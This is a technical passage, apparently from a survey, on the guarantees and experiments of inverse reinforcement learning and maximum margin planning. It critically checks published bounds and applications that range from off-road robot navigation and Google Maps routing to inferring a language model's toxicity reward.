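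The proof splits ε into two halves, one for sampling error and one for the mismatch that remains when the algorithm stops. The discounted total of a feature along a path lies between 0 and 1 once it is multiplied by 1 − γ, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of m such totals is off by more than τ to 2exp(−2τ²m). Summing this bound over the k features limits the chance that any of them is off by more than τ. If every feature's error is at most ε/(2√k), the estimate is within ε/2 of the true f_E. The policy is within ε/2 of the estimate, so it is within ε of the expert.

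With 64 features, a discount factor of 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 128/0.01² = 1.28 million and the logarithm is 7.85, so the bound requires about ten million paths. This tolerance isn't especially strict, since an ε of 1 is one per cent of the highest possible value. In theory the paths never end, and cutting each one after 459 steps adds an error of up to 1 to each feature total and still leaves 4.6 billion recorded steps.

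Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment had the same number of features and the same discount factor. Their algorithm came close to the expert's performance after only a few sampled paths, and their plot stops at 100,000 paths, one per cent of the bound. The results differ partly because the theorem covers the worst admissible reward, while the plot averages over 20 random rewards and scores the best policy the algorithm generated.

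Another part comes from the proof. Abbeel and Ng control the distance between the estimate and f_E, which is what makes the factor k appear. But the absolute true weights add up to at most 1, so the sampling error can change the value by no more than the largest error in any single feature. It is therefore enough for each feature's error to be at most ε/2, and the requirement becomes

m ≥ 2/(ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ)

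or about 157,000 paths in the example. This shortcut needs some mixture of policies to attain the estimated feature expectations, which is also the case that Abbeel and Ng's printed proof covers in full. Even the smaller number is far above what the experiment needed.

### Value lost over a sequence of problems

A learner can also receive its demonstrations one at a time. In each round it chooses weights w_t, plans the best path ŷ for them on a new map, and then sees the expert's path. Research on this setting, called online inverse linear optimisation, studies how much value the planned path loses under the true weights w*, which the learner never sees.

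Adding the suboptimality loss makes this quantity tractable:

w*·(f_E − f(ŷ)) + w_t·(f(ŷ) − f_E) = (w_t − w*)·(f(ŷ) − f_E)

If the expert is optimal, both terms on the left are non-negative, so a bound on the right-hand side bounds each of them. The right-hand side is also the regret of w_t against w* for a linear loss. Online gradient descent, which steps against f(ŷ) − f_E after each round, keeps the total regret over T rounds to the order of √T against every fixed weight vector, including w*, so the learner does not need to know w*. A zero reward minimises the suboptimality loss alone but not necessarily the sum of the two terms, because a planner that breaks ties badly still loses value under w*.

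Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, reduce the growth from √T to k log T with a method called the online Newton step, which adapts its step size in each direction to the gradients it has seen. Write r_t for the right-hand side in round t, and suppose it never exceeds b. For a small enough η, the method guarantees roughly

Σ r_t ≤ c k log T/η + η Σ r_t²

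with a constant c. Since r_t lies between 0 and b, its square is at most b r_t. Setting η = 1/(5b) makes the last term at most a fifth of the left-hand side, and moving it across leaves Σ r_t ≤ (25/4) c b k log T. Over a million rounds √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14, so the improvement is large when there are few features.

No learner can achieve regret below the order of k. Sakaue and colleagues show this by constructing k problems, each of which depends on a weight that no earlier problem has tested, so the learner can only guess its sign. They also allow for imperfect experts. If the expert's choices fall short of optimal by s in total, the regret bound grows by about √(s k log T). This increase becomes negligible per round as T grows, even if the expert is slightly suboptimal in every round. However, regret is then measured against the expert's choices rather than the best possible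 path.

In *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization*, Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya (2025) assume instead that, under the true weights, the expert's choice outscores every alternative by at least Δ times the distance between their feature vectors. Their bound on the total is proportional to 1/Δ² and does not depend on the sequence length T. The algorithm does not need to know Δ.

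For the courier on the original map, B and D are both at distance 1 from E, so Δ is the smaller true weight after scaling w* to length 1. True weights of (1,1) give Δ = 0.71 and 1/Δ² = 2, while (100, 0.01) gives Δ = 0.0001 and 1/Δ² = 100 million. The demonstrations are the same in both cases, so the learner behaves identically. The bound depends on how close w* is to weights that would change the expert's choice, which nobody can determine from the demonstrations.

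### Task loss on new maps

The guarantees for maximum margin planning concern the task loss. Ratliff and colleagues proved one in 2006 for the same round-by-round setting. They assume that the features in each state have length at most 1, and that some weight vector w* has zero hinge loss on every problem. This w* can be any vector that meets the margins, whatever the expert's real aims. They state that

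Σ L_t(ŷ_t) ≤ (1 + log T)/λ + λT‖w*‖²

and recommend λ = √(1 + log T)/(‖w*‖√T), for which they give the bound ‖w*‖√(T(1 + log T)). Substituting this λ makes each of the two terms equal to that expression, so their sum is twice the printed bound.

Deriving the inequality shows where the factor of two went. Let J_t(w) = (λ/2)‖w‖² + H_t(w) be the objective for round t, and let G be the greatest length of its subgradients at the weights that the learner visits. The learner takes steps of size 1/(λt). Because of the squared norm, J_t lies above its tangent at w_t by at least (λ/2)‖w − w_t‖². When we add up the rounds, these terms cancel the changes in the squared distance to w*, and what remains is

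Σ [J_t(w_t) − J_t(w*)] ≤ (G²/2λ)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T) ≤ G²(1 + log T)/(2λ)

The task loss is at most the hinge loss, which is at most J_t(w_t), and J_t(w*) is just (λ/2)‖w*‖². Therefore

Σ L_t(ŷ_t) ≤ G²(1 + log T)/(2λ) + λT‖w*‖²/2

Both terms now have a factor of one half. With G = 1, the recommended λ gives exactly the printed bound, so the final formula is correct in that case and the inequality before it is looser than necessary.

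But G is usually much larger than 1. The subgradient contains the difference between the feature totals of two whole paths, and limiting the features in each state to length 1 still lets these totals grow with the number of steps. Suppose the expert's path and one alternative each have 100 steps. A single feature is 1 at every step of the expert's path and 0 on the alternative, and the alternative has a task loss of 100. The weight w* = 1 meets the margin exactly. In the first round the learner has w = 0, both paths tie, and the planner may return the wrong one at a cost of 100. The printed bound for T = 1 is 1, and doubling it gives only 2. With G = 100, and with λ multiplied by G as well, the corrected bound is

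G‖w*‖√(T(1 + log T)) = 100

which is exactly the loss incurred.

Ratliff and colleagues say their regret does not depend on the size of the policy. That would be true if the features and the task loss were both averaged over steps, and in their navigation experiments they did divide each hinge loss by the length of the demonstration. The guarantee then applies to the task loss per step, which makes it weaker for long routes.

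Even the corrected bound can be very loose. For the courier, w* = (1,4) has length 4.12 and G is at most 2, so the bound for 1,000 trips is 733, or 0.73 per trip, but the planner can lose at most 5 in total. It may take the cliff road on the first trip, losing 4, and the bumpy route on the second, losing 1. After those two updates, both weights remain positive and the planner always returns E.

In 2007, Ratliff and colleagues dropped the assumption of a perfect w* by adding the total hinge loss of w*, Σ H_t(w*), to the right-hand side of the bound. The theorem then applies to noisy experts, but it is not always informative. For the ten couriers who split four, three and three, the lowest possible average hinge under the zero-one loss is 1, so the bound allows a mistake on every trip.

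### From a sequence to a fresh problem

The 2007 paper also turns the round-by-round result into a guarantee for a new problem drawn from the same distribution as the training problems. With probability at least 1 − δ, the averaged weights w̄ satisfy

expected task loss of w̄ ≤ (1/T) Σ H_t(w_t) + √((2/T) log(1/δ))

The weights w_t depend only on earlier problems, so H_t(w_t) measures their hinge loss on a problem they were not fitted to. Over many rounds, the average of these losses is close to the average of the expected hinge losses. By convexity, the expected hinge loss of the averaged weights w̄ is no higher than that average, which is why the theorem applies to w̄ and not to the last weights. Because the task loss never exceeds the hinge loss, the bound also holds for the expected task loss of w̄.

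The square-root term is correct for hinge losses between 0 and 1. If the losses can reach 4, we have to multiply the term by 4, which raises it from 0.08 to 0.31 for 1,000 problems and δ = 0.05.

The bound is vacuous at w = 0. Since H_t(0) is the largest task loss on problem t, the bound guarantees only that a learner that stays at zero has an expected task loss of at most the largest possible task loss plus a positive number. If zero minimises the expected hinge, no weights have an expected hinge below the largest task loss, so any learner can get an informative bound only by luck in the sample.

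The hinge loss still gives a better guarantee than the suboptimality loss. Sakaue and colleagues prove that, on fresh problems, the expected suboptimality loss of the averaged weights exceeds that of w* by an amount that shrinks as 1/√T. The zero reward would satisfy this guarantee perfectly with no data, so they exclude it from the permitted weights for this result. With the hinge, the zero reward gets a bad bound, so a designer who computes the bound can see that something is wrong.

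Taskar and colleagues had already proved a margin bound for structured outputs in 2003, by a different method. Their bound limits the share of wrong letters in a word. It is the sum of the training error when every incorrect word gets a bonus for each wrong letter and a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√T. That term grows with the length of w divided by the size of the bonus, and with the logarithm of the number of letters. At w = 0 the bonus alone determines which word is chosen, so all letters count as wrong and this bound is uninformative too.

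Ratliff and colleagues point out that their bound removes the logarithm of the output length. The comparison is fair if their hinge loss is also an average per letter. If it counts wrong letters, the largest possible hinge loss grows with the output length, so the bound again depends on the length, this time in proportion to it rather than to its logarithm.

PAC-Bayesian bounds, which researchers have also applied to structured prediction, concern weights drawn at random from a distribution around w. Take a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction, and a reference distribution of the same shape around zero. For task losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a standard bound on the gap between expected loss and average training loss is

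√((‖w‖²/2 + log(2√T/δ))/(2T))

A longer w increases this gap but makes the planner's choice less sensitive to the random draw. After 1,000 trips along E with w = (1,4), about 84% of draws have two positive weights and lead the planner to choose E. The average task loss is 0.16, and the bound for new trips is 0.51.

At w = 0, the same calculation gives an average loss of 1.9 and a bound of 2.1, well below the maximum of 4. This bound applies to random rewards scattered around zero. It does not cover the zero reward itself, under which the planner may always take the cliff road, so the low value does not show an advantage over the other two bounds.

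### Few mistakes under a uniform margin

On the courier's map, the planner stopped making mistakes after two trips, while the regret bound kept growing. A mistake is a round in which the planner's path differs from the expert's. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) gives conditions under which the number of mistakes is finite. The main condition is a uniform margin, which means there is a permitted weight vector w̄, called a witness, under which the expert's path beats every alternative by at least κ on every problem. The algorithm updates its weights only after a mistake.

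The proof extends an old argument about the perceptron, an early classifier. When the planner makes a mistake, its path scores at least as high as the expert's under w_t but at least κ lower under w̄. Hence

(w_t − w̄)·(f(ŷ) − f_E) ≥ κ

After N mistakes, the left-hand sides add up to at least Nκ. Gradient descent keeps the same sum below CW√(2N), where C is the greatest distance between the expert's features and those of an alternative, and W is the greatest distance between two permitted weight vectors. Both can hold only if

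N ≤ 2C²W²/κ²

The argument can use any weights that explain all of the expert's choices with a clear margin, not just the true weights, because the learner reacts only to those choices. Suppose the courier's weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, so that W = √2, and suppose the true weights are (0.99, 0.01). Their margin is 0.01, which gives a limit of 40,000 mistakes. The weights (0.5, 0.5) explain the same choices with a margin of 0.5, which gives a limit of 16. Sakaue and colleagues' gap condition, by contrast, applies to the true weights.

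For the same reason, a learner that has stopped making mistakes may still have the wrong reward. On the original map, weights of (0.3, 0.7) always return E, but they would return a different route from the true weights if roadworks closed E. If the sequence includes closed roads, the margin has to hold on both maps, and the best witness is (2/3, 1/3), with a margin of 1/3 and a limit of 72 mistakes. The learner will then find out that w₁ is larger than w₂, but not whether it is twice or 99 times as large. The theorem also does not limit when the mistakes occur, so if the first closed road appears after a million trips, the learner may make its next mistake then.

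The margin is always positive when paths have whole-number features with a limited range, such as counts of cells of each terrain, and the expert's best choice is unique. But it may be extremely small. With ten terrain types whose counts each vary by up to 10, Kitaoka guarantees a margin of only about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸, which bounds gradient descent's mistakes at about 10³⁸.

The bound on lost value survives much better. With the online Newton step, it depends on the margin only through a logarithm:

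total value lost ≤ CW(1 + 2k log(2 + 2CW/κ))

In the terrain example, this bound is about 39,000, equal to 3,900 trips that each lose the maximum of 10. The bound doesn't depend on T, so it improves on the k log T bound once the sequence is long enough. Kitaoka reports that another 2026 result, by Dewasurendra, achieves a bound of order k without any margin, but the method needs to store up to ⌈log₂ T⌉(12T)^k weights, or 1.4 billion for two features and 1,000 trips.

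All of Kitaoka's guarantees require an expert who never errs. If couriers choose different routes on the same map, no witness can rank each route above the others, and the number of the learner's mistakes is unbounded.

### When the recovered reward is correct

Komanduru and Honorio seek a correct reward, meaning one that makes the expert's policy optimal. For the courier on route E, any two positive weights are correct. Their learner is given the expert's action in every state but not the transition probabilities. It uses samples only to estimate these probabilities, so their sample counts are not numbers of demonstrations. Maximum margin planning does not have this source of error, because the planner already has a model of the map.

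Their key condition is β-strict separability. In Ng and Russell's notation, where P holds the transition probabilities of the expert's action and P_a those of another action a, there must be a reward R* whose absolute values sum to 1 and for which

(P − P_a)(I − γP)⁻¹R* ≥ β > 0

in every state and for every other action a. Like Kitaoka's w̄, this R* is only a witness. The condition fails for the agent that stays put in each of two states, where only constant rewards fit. In such cases the slightest estimation error can make the problem unsolvable or make it look easy, and no finite number of samples is enough.

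To find a reward, Komanduru and Honorio minimise the sum of its absolute values subject to a lead of at least 1 in every state, using the estimated probabilities. This is a support vector machine with one class and no slack, and the fixed lead of 1 rules out zero. Suppose every entry of the estimated matrices (P − P_a)(I − γP)⁻¹ is within ε of its true value. Under the estimates, the witness still leads by at least β − ε, so R*/(β − ε) meets the constraints. The solution R̂ has the smallest sum of absolute values, which is therefore at most 1/(β − ε). Going back to the true probabilities can reduce a lead by at most ε times that sum:

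true lead of R̂ ≥ 1 − ε/(β − ε)

This is not negative as long as ε ≤ β/2, so the solution is correct.

It remains to count the samples that make ε this small. With n states, q actions, and a probability of at least α of reaching each state in one step, Komanduru and Honorio need

m ≥ (64/(αβ²)) × (((n−1)γ + 1)/(1−γ)²)² × log(4nq/δ)

The main experiment had seven states, seven actions, β ≈ 0.0032 and γ = 0.1. With seven states, α is at most 1/7, so for δ = 0.05 the formula gives a sample size of at least 1.4 billion. With the same β, a discount factor of 0.99 would make the sample size about 1.2 billion times larger.

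In the experiment, which used 30 random problems per setting, the method reached a 100% success rate at slightly more samples than the plotted theoretical number. If that number were sufficient, the method should have succeeded by then, so the plotted line presumably leaves out the constants. Without them, (n²/β²) log(nq) is about 19 million. Ng and Russell's linear program did much worse on the same estimates, probably because it accepts a lead of zero in some states, which a small estimation error can turn negative. The test of success also accepted leads of zero, so a method that returned the zero reward would have passed every time.

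A user can check the answer without knowing β. If ε times the sum of the absolute values of R̂ is below 1, every true lead is positive. The user needs only the recovered reward and an upper limit on the estimation error.

To find how many samples are unavoidable, Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build a family of problems that have nearly the same transition probabilities but need different rewards. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, limits how reliably any method can tell which of these problems produced the data. For seven states and β = 0.0032, any method given fewer than about 370 samples fails at least half the time on this family. All five methods they tested succeeded less than half the time near or below that number.

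The gap between 370 and 1.4 billion is hard to see when the two results are summarised as a lower bound of n log n and an upper bound of n² log(nq), because the upper bound's summary treats α and β as constants. In the family of problems behind the n log n result, α is 1/n and β shrinks as n^(−3/2), so the upper bound grows as n⁶ log n. Nobody has shown which of the two bounds is closer to the true value.

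*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (Dexter, Bello and Honorio, 2021) extends the approach to states on an interval. It writes the transition densities as sums of basis functions, such as sines and cosines, and estimates a p × p table of coefficients from sampled moves. A linear program then finds the reward with the smallest coefficients that gives the expert's action a lead of at least 1 at a grid of states. The lead could drop between grid points, so the theorem also limits how fast it can change. If the grid spacing is c and the rate of change is at most ρ, the number of samples grows as p² log(p/δ)/(β − cρ)², and β has to exceed cρ. The resources required grow exponentially with the number of state dimensions, unless the dimensions split into small groups that evolve independently, in which case the learner can solve each group separately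 and add up the rewards.

The theorem also requires a bound Δ < 1/(2γ) on the size of the coefficient table. In one experiment, Dexter and colleagues found the predicted linear relation between log(1/δ) and the number of samples divided by p². But they list γ = 0.7 and Δ = 1.45 for that experiment, and 1/(2γ) is only 0.71. If Δ has the same meaning in both places, the theorem does not cover this experiment. This is easy to miss because the formula contains the fourth power of 1/2 − γΔ, which is positive even when the condition fails.

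## Recovered rewards in experiments

All of these guarantees take the features as given, but choosing good features is often hard. Ratliff and colleagues list this difficulty among roboticists' most common complaints about machine learning. One response is to let the algorithm build new features during training. This makes the reward more flexible, but it also creates more ways for the reward to fit a demonstration without capturing the demonstrator's goals.

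Experiments with margin-trained rewards test imitation, transfer or agreement. Imitation tests check whether planned behaviour resembles the expert's on held-out problems of the same kind. Transfer tests change something, such as the region or the planner. Agreement tests compare the learned reward with one the experimenters know. Only agreement is direct evidence about the reward, and few studies measure it.

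### Turning the planner's mistakes into features

Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues (2006), in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, introduced MMPBoost, which extends maximum margin planning with learned features. In 2009, Ratliff and colleagues published a simpler successor called LEARCH, short for "learning to search". Instead of a weighted sum, the cost is now any function c(x) of a cell's features x. With l for the penalty at each cell, the hinge loss of one demonstration is

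H = Σ c(x) along the expert's path − min over y of Σ [c(x) − l] along y

Suppose we could change c at each feature vector separately. The derivative of H with respect to c(x) would then be

N_E(x) − N*(x)

where N_E(x) is the number of cells with features x on the expert's path and N*(x) is the number on the loss-augmented path. To reduce the hinge, the cost should rise where the loss-augmented path has more such cells and fall where the expert's path has more. This derivative, taken at every x at once, is the functional gradient.

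It only covers feature vectors that occur on the two paths, so the algorithm has to generalise it. It labels each cell on the loss-augmented path +1 and each cell on the expert's path −1, and trains an ordinary classifier or regressor h to predict the label from the features. MMPBoost adds the output of h to the list of features. LEARCH adds a small multiple of h directly to the logarithm of the cost:

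log c(x) ← log c(x) + α h(x)

The logarithm keeps every cost positive, as A* requires. It also rules out the zero reward, but training starts from another trivial reward, a constant cost of 1 per cell. The hinge is convex in the costs but not in their logarithms, so the minimiser may no longer be unique. LEARCH also relies on early stopping rather than an explicit penalty on the size of the reward.

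If h is linear, the final cost has the form exp(w·x). This version removes one weakness of the original method, whose learned costs depended on the units of the features, because least-squares regression makes the same predictions whatever units are used.

A more flexible h can fit demonstrations that linear rewards could not. One example is the expert whose road is halfway between the bumpy route B and the cliff road D. The smooth half of this road avoids the cliff, so its cells have features (1,1), while the bumpy half runs along the cliff and has features (0,0). B's cells are all (0,1) and D's are all (1,0). Once B and D have each been the worst violator, h should return −1 at (1,1) and (0,0) and +1 at (0,1) and (1,0). A decision tree with two levels of questions can do this, but a linear function cannot, because its values at the first two points have the same sum as its values at the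 other two.

If the tree's output is used as a feature, a cost of 4 for B's and D's kinds of cell and 0 for the expert's meets both margins, so the hinge loss is zero. But under this cost, a bumpy cliff road is as good as a smooth, safe one. A reward of 8 for smooth, safe cells and 0 for all others is much more plausible, but it also has zero hinge loss, so the demonstration isn't enough to choose between them.

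### Off-road driving, footsteps and grasps

Ratliff and colleagues first compared linear maximum margin planning with the log-linear version of LEARCH on a satellite image, using only smoothed copies of the greyscale picture as features. On a held-out region, the best linear cost was nearly trivial, varying so little between cells that the planner took the shortest path, as it would under a constant cost. LEARCH produced a route like the expert's after six iterations. It also had a clearly lower validation loss on a similar problem with better features. Both tests measure imitation on new terrain.

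The main application was Crusher, a six-wheeled vehicle built to cross rough country. An expert drew example paths on overhead images, and LEARCH learned a cost map for the planner. On a site of about 60 km², the learned map's average validation loss was 0.551, compared with 0.675 for a map engineers tuned by hand. The validation paths came from a team member who had not been directly involved in developing the overhead maps. Neural networks and regression trees often overfitted the training paths. A mostly linear cost with a few features learned by small regression trees worked best overall.

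Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, separate the effect of better features from the effect of better weights. On a smaller site, engineers sorted the terrain into classes and chose a cost for each. This took an hour of expert time and gave a validation loss of 0.56. With 12 minutes of drawing demonstrations, LEARCH reached 0.52 using the same classes and 0.43 using the full features. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from information the classes had discarded.

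Human demonstrations needed two adjustments. The first was needed because people often draw paths that are slightly too long. If an expert crosses 24 cells of grass where 20 would be enough, the expert's path contributes 24 labels of −1 and the shorter path contributes 20 of +1. Training then keeps lowering the cost of grass, although no positive cost can make the longer path optimal. Silver and colleagues give each path the same total weight so that the two sets of labels cancel. The second adjustment replaces the drawn path with the cheapest path inside a narrow corridor around it, which smooths out small errors but makes the objective non-convex. Both adjustments reduced the validation loss on human demonstrations, although corridors that were too wide increased it.

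Silver and colleagues also generated paths from a known cost function and trained LEARCH on them. Balancing made little difference because every path was optimal under the known cost. The setup was ideal for testing whether the learned costs agreed with the true ones, but they scored the held-out paths and did not compare the costs. More training paths gave better held-out paths, which is evidence only that LEARCH imitated the paths.

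In the field, the team drove Crusher over the same course with the learned and the hand-tuned overhead maps. It judged the driving quality of each run by the total cost of the ground Crusher crossed, computed from onboard sensor data with a separate cost function that engineers had tuned by hand. The total cost was 11,108 with the learned map and 14,385 with the hand-tuned map at one site, and 17,942 and 21,220 at another, although the learned map's routes were slightly longer.

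The onboard sensors later got a learned cost function too, but it did not transfer well from one planner to the other. Crusher has a global planner, which finds a route to the goal, and a local planner, which chooses among a small set of short manoeuvres that the vehicle can perform. Silver and colleagues trained one cost function with the global planner and then drove with the local one. Over 295 legs between waypoints, the vehicle made 0.054 safety stops per leg (about 16 in total), compared with 0.027 (about 8) with the hand-tuned costs. The learned costs were too low to make the local planner steer around obstacles. Training with the local planner reduced the rate to 0.034, and a version that first converted the demonstrations into manoeuvres the planner could perform reduced it to 0.030. Neither rate differed significantly from that of the hand-tuned costs.

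The drivers' preferences were the same throughout, so the learned costs must include both those preferences and whatever correction a particular planner needs to produce the demonstrated behaviour.

The results for legged locomotion and grasping are less detailed, presented as pictures without error rates. For a four-legged robot, LEARCH learned to choose the next foothold from 961 candidates, using small neural networks and examples from a person operating the robot remotely. The features described the terrain under the foot, how far the leg had to stretch, and how stable the stance would be. On rough ground, the learned costs were lower for cracks that gave firm footing, which the operator had also favoured. For a robotic hand, Ratliff and colleagues trained on 22 grasps and predicted the one they had left out, repeating this for different objects. They report that the predictions usually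 generalised well. Both tests measure imitation.

### Driving styles with irrelevant features

Learned features are less helpful when most of the original ones are irrelevant. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) proposed FIRL, which both selects relevant features and combines them. They compared it with earlier methods on a simulated highway with two driving styles. The lawful driver went fast except in the right lane, and the outlaw went fast except near police cars. For the lawful style, the table gives the share of mispredicted actions, the distance between the learned and the expert's feature expectations, and the average speed.

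| Method | Mispredicted | Feature distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| MMPBoost, starting from a speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| MMPBoost, starting from a lane feature | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

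MMPBoost did no better than linear maximum margin planning, and both soon slowed to the lowest speed. Levine and colleagues explain that the irrelevant features overwhelm MMPBoost because its classifiers use only the expert's path and the current best path, whereas FIRL uses every state. With only two paths, a classifier can easily select an irrelevant feature that happens to separate them.

Levine and colleagues also ran versions of MMPBoost that started with a single feature and could add the others only through a classifier. The version that started with a speed feature matched the lawful expert's average speed exactly, but its policies had failures that average speed did not reveal. The lawful policy sometimes reached that average by speeding in the right lane, and the outlaw policy often sped near police cars.

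Abbeel and Ng's method did only slightly better than random behaviour. Its guarantee applies to a mixture of policies or a suitable choice from its list, so testing one reward or one policy could understate its performance. The comparison also favours FIRL, since Levine and colleagues designed that method for problems with many irrelevant features.

These numbers measure how closely the learned policies imitate the demonstrations. The accompanying videos show the policies of FIRL, maximum margin planning, and Abbeel and Ng's method on a new stretch of highway, so the videos also test transfer. None of the measurements compares the learned rewards with a known reward.

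### Routes in Google Maps

Margin methods have difficulty with noisy experts even with much more data. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports experiments on a road network of 200 million states, with 110 million training trips and up to 360 million reward parameters. It introduces Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), an algorithm that includes several earlier methods as special cases.

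RHIP first runs an ordinary planner to find the value of the best route from each road segment to the destination. Starting from these values, it runs H rounds of soft value iteration, the recursion behind maximum causal entropy. This models a driver who chooses turns at random for H steps, with better turns more likely, and then follows the best route. An infinite H gives maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. H = 1 gives a junction-noise model like the one that Ziebart and colleagues tested on taxi routes. With H = 0, the driver follows the best route from the start, so the gradient is computed by comparing the demonstration with that single route. If the reward also includes the margin terms, that route is the loss-augmented one, and the algorithm is maximum margin planning.

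The team compared these methods in nine metropolitan areas. The table shows how often the planned driving route exactly matched the driver's on held-out trips.

| Reward model | Maximum margin planning | Maximum entropy | RHIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 42.4% | 45.2% | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 42.4% | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| One weight per road segment | 48.5% | 49.2% | 49.3% |
| Network plus segment weights | 46.8% | 50.1% | 50.3% |

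The fastest route matched 40.3% of trips, and a hand-tuned cost with penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads matched 42.7%. Linear maximum margin planning started training from the hand-tuned cost and ended with a slightly lower match rate. The overlap between planned and actual routes also fell, from 68.2% to 65.3%. For two-wheelers, it matched 46.9% of trips, compared with 44.8% for the hand-tuned cost and 49.1% for maximum entropy.

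Noise is the most likely explanation. Drivers often disagree about the best route, and the average trip covers about 100 road segments, so a single route rarely has the majority that the hinge loss requires. The implementation may also have contributed. Maximum margin planning used a fixed bias slightly larger than the margin, presumably to keep the augmented costs positive. If this bias adds a cost to every segment, it favours routes with few segments, whatever drivers prefer.

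Giving each road segment its own weight shrinks the gap between maximum margin planning and maximum entropy from 2.8 points to 0.7. The choice of reward model therefore mattered more than the choice of loss, but the weights do not necessarily describe what drivers want. In Nottingham, the map marked a segment as private property because of a gate, but the gate is never closed. Training gave the segment a large positive reward, which corrected the error in the map.

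Weights like these can memorise a demonstration, as indicator features for single cells can, but this matters less here because the held-out trips use the same roads on different dates. The team also tested regional reward models outside their own regions. Accuracy dropped, which suggests that some of what the models learned was local. This experiment tested how well the regional models transfer, while the comparison of losses measured only imitation.

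The final worldwide model used RHIP with a network and segment weights, and took 1.4 GPU-years to train. It matched 49.6% of driving routes, compared with 42.8% for the hand-tuned cost function. In the smaller experiments, a horizon of 10 gave the best accuracy and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. The main practical advantage of maximum margin planning is that it plans only one best route per step, and RHIP keeps much of this advantage when it uses a random policy over only a short horizon.

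### The reward behind a language model's training

Developers often train a language model to produce text that a reward model scores highly. Someone who sees only the trained model's outputs can try to infer that reward. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning from Failures* for models trained to avoid toxic language, building on earlier attempts to reconstruct training goals with inverse reinforcement learning. They knew the true reward, the score of a public toxicity classifier, so they tested how well the inferred reward agreed with it.

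They treat a complete output as a single action, so there are no later states to plan for. For each prompt they collect one output o⁺ from the trained model and one output o⁻ from the original model, and they assume that o⁺ is better. If the list of alternatives contains only o⁻, with a constant task loss M, the structured hinge becomes

max(0, M − Δ), where Δ = R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)

This is the binary hinge loss again. It requires no loss-augmented planning, but it does not search for the worst violator. The reward only has to separate the outputs of two models, so it may give a high score to bad text that neither model produced. For the maximum entropy baseline, the loss on each pair is log(1 + exp(−Δ/τ)), a smooth version of the hinge, where τ controls how sharply the loss changes.

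Patel and colleagues add a second loss for "failures", which are pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or almost equally. In the max-margin version, these pairs have to meet a larger margin. The authors prove that this shrinks the set of rewards that satisfy all the constraints, and conclude that the reward becomes less ambiguous. But any linear reward that meets a margin of M on every pair also meets the larger margin once it is scaled up, so the stricter constraints rule out small rewards but no rankings. Any improvement must come from how the extra loss affects training.

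The experiments used 20,000 pairs per model. The next table gives results on test pairs for Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters. F1 and AUC measure how well the recovered reward separates preferred from non-preferred outputs, and higher is better. STARC measures the recovered reward's distance from the true reward after removing differences of scale and shift, from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for an exact opposite.

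| Method | F1 | AUC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Max-margin, failures from labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Max-margin, failures from small leads | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from small leads | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

Max-margin came slightly closer to the true reward than the other baseline. Using toxicity labels to find failures brought both methods closer, but the labels contain information about the true reward that the baselines did not have.

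The versions that find failures from small leads need no labels. Patel and colleagues write that the max-margin variant has the lowest STARC error, up to 24% below the baselines, but in their table its error is the highest, at 0.850, which is 24% above one baseline's 0.686. If the table is right, the reward that best predicted which output was preferred was further from the true reward than either baseline's, so good predictions on pairs are not evidence that a method has recovered the reward.

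Patel and colleagues also used the inferred rewards to retrain a model. Toxicity fell to about 6% with a failure-aware reward and 9% with a standard one, compared with 4% with the true reward. This tests whether an inferred reward is useful for training, which depends on the text the model produces during training and does not require the inferred and true rewards to agree on all text. When few of the pairs contrasted a toxic output with a non-toxic one, every method recovered the reward less well, and the failure-aware version was sometimes slightly worse than the baselines.
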